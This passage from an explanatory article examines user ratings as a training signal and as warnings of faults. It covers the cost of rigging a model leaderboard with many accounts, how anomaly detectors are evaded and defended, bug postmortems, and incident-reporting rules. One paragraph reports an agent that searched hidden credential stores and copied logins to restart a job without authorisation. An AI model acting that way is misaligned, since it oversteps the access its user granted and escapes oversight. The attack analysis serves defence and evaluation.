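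$$\text{cost} = \lceil N/m \rceil \, c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, and $m$ is the most the site allows per account. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Each account costs the attacker $c_{\text{account}}$, each action costs $c_{\text{action}}$, and preparing the attack costs $c_{\text{setup}}$. With no defences, preparation was almost the only expense, at about $440.

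Limits per account reduce $m$. An attacker limited to 500 requests per account would need 412 accounts to move a model from fifth place to first, or 4,120 accounts if the limit were 50. Requiring a login with a phone number or an established email address makes each account more expensive. But strict limits also stop enthusiastic honest users, and people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous.

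The site can also ignore votes on requests it has seen before. The researchers estimate that preparing each new request would cost an attacker about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for those 206,000 requests. But honest users often ask the same things, so this also discards good votes. It would also do little against a company promoting its own model, because the company has easier ways to recognise that model's answers.

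A company could let people rate its assistant as much as they like but train on only a limited number of ratings from each account. If an attack needed 100 dishonest ratings and each account could contribute two, the attacker would need 50 accounts. Meta already removes near-duplicate conversations from the training data for its characters, which might also weaken an attack that repeats one claim. Neither measure would protect gameable users, because they are thousands of separate people giving honest ratings.

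Anomaly detection looks for accounts that rate unusually. The leaderboard researchers compare each person's votes with what a typical user would do. In slightly simplified form, their measure is

$$T = -2 \sum_i \ln P(x_i)$$

where $P(x_i)$ is the probability that a typical user would cast vote $x_i$. Twenty votes that typical users would each cast 80% of the time give a $T$ of about 9. If the probability for each vote is only 20%, $T$ is about 64, and the site may decide to investigate.

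This method caught simulated attackers who voted at random whenever their target didn't appear, but it failed against those who used the public ranking to imitate typical voters. The researchers responded by publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who imitated it would make detectable mistakes. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

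The test also flags some honest users. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of typical users would fail by chance. People with unusual tastes would fail more often, and removing their votes would make the remaining ones even less representative. A detector can't distinguish a sincere campaign from an attack. If the 21,000 people who signed the petition to save GPT-4o had all pressed thumbs-down on its successor, their sincere ratings would have looked coordinated.

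Checking the answers may be more effective than checking the people who rate them. Before training on a well-rated answer, a company could look up its factual claims and run its code through a security scanner. A false report about the stock market should fail such a check however many accounts approved of it. OpenAI already has a grading model check new models' answers like this, but checking training data would cost much more, because the company would have to examine every answer it wanted to use. Some claims have no reliable source to check against, and a grading model can make the same mistakes as the assistant. Fact-checking also can't catch a nudge such as the question about New York's weather, because it contains no false statement.

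## Can users' reports reveal faults and harms that testing missed?

A company that finds its users' ratings too biased or too easy to manipulate for training can still use them as warnings of possible problems. Staff can check each report before acting on it, so a mistaken or dishonest one wastes some of their time but doesn't change the model.

Users have noticed several faults before companies' tests detected them, including GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such cases. In both, users were right that something had gone wrong, but Anthropic took weeks to find all the causes.

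### Three bugs in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback. In late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, it opened an investigation and found three bugs in the systems that run its models (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*).

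Starting on 5 August, one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers meant for a version that could handle much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

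Another bug, which appeared on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The last bug affected how Claude chose its next token. A model calculates a probability for every possible token and picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding these, which occasionally left out the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until 26 August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

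Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, checked some answers by hand and released changes to small groups first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

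Specific reports were more useful than the number of complaints. Engineers undid the token-selection change for the Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September. They then noticed that users were reporting similar problems with Opus 3, and undid the change there on 12 September. Conversations that users submit with a thumbs-down also give engineers examples they might not otherwise be allowed to see. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public notice about the incident, marked it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

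Anthropic doesn't show that the first bug caused the earliest complaints, and the bug affected so few requests that many of those complaints may have had other causes. A small fault is also hard to see in the ratings. Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day, and users press thumbs-down on 0.5% of normal answers and 5% of those a bug has damaged.

| Share of answers damaged | Thumbs-down per day | Increase |
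|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | – |
| 0.8% | 53,600 | 7% |
| 16% | 122,000 | 144% |

Anyone would notice the last row, but a 7% rise could also come from a school holiday or a redesigned button. The company could spot the smaller fault far more easily if it recorded which server produced each answer, because answers from the faulty servers would get a thumbs-down at ten times the normal rate.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

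In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code. In April it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes to the product.

The first was itself a response to feedback. Users had complained that Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, a medium level of reasoning effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so the company made it the default on 4 March. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company went back to high effort. Its tests had detected the loss of quality but couldn't show how much users would mind.

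The next problem came from a bug in a change that Anthropic released on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the tool then cleared it on every later turn as well. Claude carried on working with less and less record of what it was doing, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

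The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, the company used two of its models to review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given related code, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Better automated review might therefore catch some such faults before users report them.

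On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model's final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more, and the text between its actions to 25 words. Weeks of tests had found no harm. While investigating users' complaints, staff ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to the prompt.

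| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest token left out | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 17 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
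| Limits on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic hasn't published the share of Claude Code traffic that the 2026 faults affected. It says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback through the tool or posting reproducible examples.

Users were less reliable about the cause. Some suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening the model, which Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, denied in a 14 April article in Fortune (2026). Outsiders can't fully check his denial, but the bugs explain much of what users saw. The suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default effort, though it had told users about the change in the product.

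### Complaints that OpenAI could not trace

Some complaints never lead to a clear fault. Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. The company's main product figures and its staff's own experience showed no obvious decline, but it assigned a group of engineers to work only on the complaints for a week (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

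The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it. It also moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers and began sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

It did find smaller problems. A bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. The model also became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation several times to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. Users were also connecting more outside tools, although the team recommends simple setups. Part of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex.

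Users complained that tasks were taking longer, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, engineers saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which could make the whole job slow even if each response was fast.

A week's search by the company that makes the product can't prove that nothing larger was wrong. But complaints about decline can lead to more complaints, because someone who has read that an assistant is getting worse may blame the decline for an ordinary mistake. A company could test for this by giving users the old and new versions without saying which is which.

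### From a flagged answer to a test question

A later model can repeat a mistake that was fixed in an earlier one, so OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users flagged factual errors. In recent reports, the company measures whether the new model's answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged.

The table's results for six models come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) and safety reports on later models.

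| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false; answers 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; answers contain an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; flagged errors repeated significantly less often |
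| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; flagged errors repeated significantly less often |

The direction is consistent, but the percentages can't be combined across releases because the test conversations and methods may have changed. OpenAI's figure of 23% for GPT-5.5 is also ambiguous. Read literally, it is possible only if fewer than 82% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since otherwise GPT-5.5's share of correct claims would exceed 100%. OpenAI may have meant that false claims became 23% less common.

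The small improvement in GPT-5.5's whole answers has a simpler explanation, which is that it makes more claims in each answer. Suppose an older model makes 10 claims per answer and 5% of them are false. If the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%$$

Now suppose a newer model's claims are false only 3.85% of the time, which is 23% less often, but it makes 13 of them. The share is then

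$$1 - 0.9615^{13} = 40\%$$

The newer model's individual claims are more likely to be correct, and it gives users a larger amount of correct information. But it is no better for someone who needs an answer with no errors.

Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether a model still makes mistakes that bothered people, but not for measuring how often it makes mistakes in general. OpenAI warns in its report on GPT-6 Astra that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in normal use. A company needs a sample of ordinary conversations to measure the normal rate. OpenAI used such a sample for GPT-5 and found a major factual error in 11.6% of the fast model's answers with web browsing turned on.

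Even the size of an improvement can differ a lot between flagged conversations and others. GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations, but 52.5% fewer on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine and law. For GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI reports that error rates fell by roughly 30% on flagged conversations and over 60% on high-stakes ones.

In those cases the flagged conversations understated the gain elsewhere, but they could also overstate it. Suppose an assistant makes a million errors a day, and users would notice 200,000 of them. A new model cuts the noticeable errors by 60%, to 80,000, but increases the errors users don't notice by 15%, from 800,000 to 920,000. The flagged conversations would show a big improvement, although the total number of errors would still be a million.

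Readers also need to know which conversations a company tested and how many. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but doesn't identify the conversations used. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the company had changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the launch figures were its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the safety report didn't give the number of test items. People outside OpenAI need that number to work out the margin of error.

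### Finding one report among 50,000

A fault that affects 16% of requests is easy to notice, but rare, serious harms are much harder to find. If one answer in 100,000 is seriously harmful, the assistant with 10 million answers and 50,000 thumbs-down a day gives 100 such answers daily. If users report 1% of them, the company gets one report of a seriously harmful answer a day, among 49,999 other thumbs-down.

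Reading a random sample of the answers that users gave a thumbs-down would hardly help. A team that read 1,000 of them a day would find a harmful one about once every 50 days, compared with about once every 100 days if it read 1,000 random answers a day. The rate only doubles because users give a thumbs-down to 1% of harmful answers and 0.5% of all answers.

The company could have a model sort the reports. If the model flagged 90% of the true reports and 1% of the rest, staff would have about 500 to read each day. Only about one in 550 would be true, so staff might start to skim. A separate form for serious harm would help more, if people used it. If the true report arrived with 200 others, each with a written explanation, a small team could read them all.

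Counting thumbs-down ratings wouldn't reveal a change either. If the harm became twice as common, the daily total would rise from 50,000 to 50,001, while chance alone typically moves it by a couple of hundred. But if staff could pick out the true reports, they would see about 14 a week instead of seven. Chance would produce 14 or more in only about 1% of normal weeks.

A company can also look for rare harms without waiting for complaints. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label the results. It estimated that, without other safeguards, about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers might break OpenAI's rules on harassment. At that rate, the invented service would give 5,600 such answers a day.

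These estimates are rough. When OpenAI used the same approach to simulate GPT-5.5's behaviour and compared the results with real use, the typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The labels can also be wrong. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear about ten times in a million rewritten ones. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, staff would have to find those ten among about 1,000 false alarms.

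### Harms that nobody reports

The calculation assumes that users report 1% of harmful answers. For some harms the figure is probably close to zero, because people rarely complain about answers they welcome and can't report errors they don't notice.

Other harms fall on people who never see the conversation. A convincing scam email harms its recipient but pleases the user who asked the assistant to write it. A landlord who uses an assistant to compare applicants may be happy with a summary that treats one of them unfairly. That applicant can't rate the summary and may not know that an assistant was involved.

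Agents can cause such harms while completing the task a user gave them. In one case inside OpenAI, a job that GPT-5.6 Sol was running couldn't read its files. The model searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied some to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorised it to search for or copy credentials. A user who saw only that the job was running again would have had no reason to complain. OpenAI describes the case in a summary from its monitoring system, which examines what the model does and so doesn't depend on user complaints.

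Companies need that kind of monitoring, along with tests and a way for outsiders to report harm, because more thumbs-down ratings from satisfied users would not replace them.

### What the rules ask for

Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Developers are supposed to use these reports to improve their filters and moderation. The rule does little for people who are harmed by someone else's use of an app.

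The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is broader but voluntary. It recommends that organisations give users and affected communities a way to report problems and challenge a system's outputs, and that they use this feedback when evaluating the system. It also recommends that plans for monitoring systems after release include collecting and assessing users' input. The landlord's applicant would count as affected, but would first have to find out that the landlord had used an assistant.

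The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Users' reports can supply some of this data, though the Act doesn't require providers to offer a feedback button. The requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

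Providers of high-risk systems must also tell the authorities about serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They must generally do so within 15 days of learning of an incident, or 10 if someone has died. A general-purpose assistant isn't automatically high-risk, but companies whose most powerful models pose what the Act calls systemic risk have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

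The Act also lets anyone with grounds to think that a company has violated it complain to the authorities, even if they don't use the product. This matters for harms to third parties, because the 15-day limit starts only when someone responsible for the system learns of the incident, and they may never learn of it if only satisfied users can report problems.
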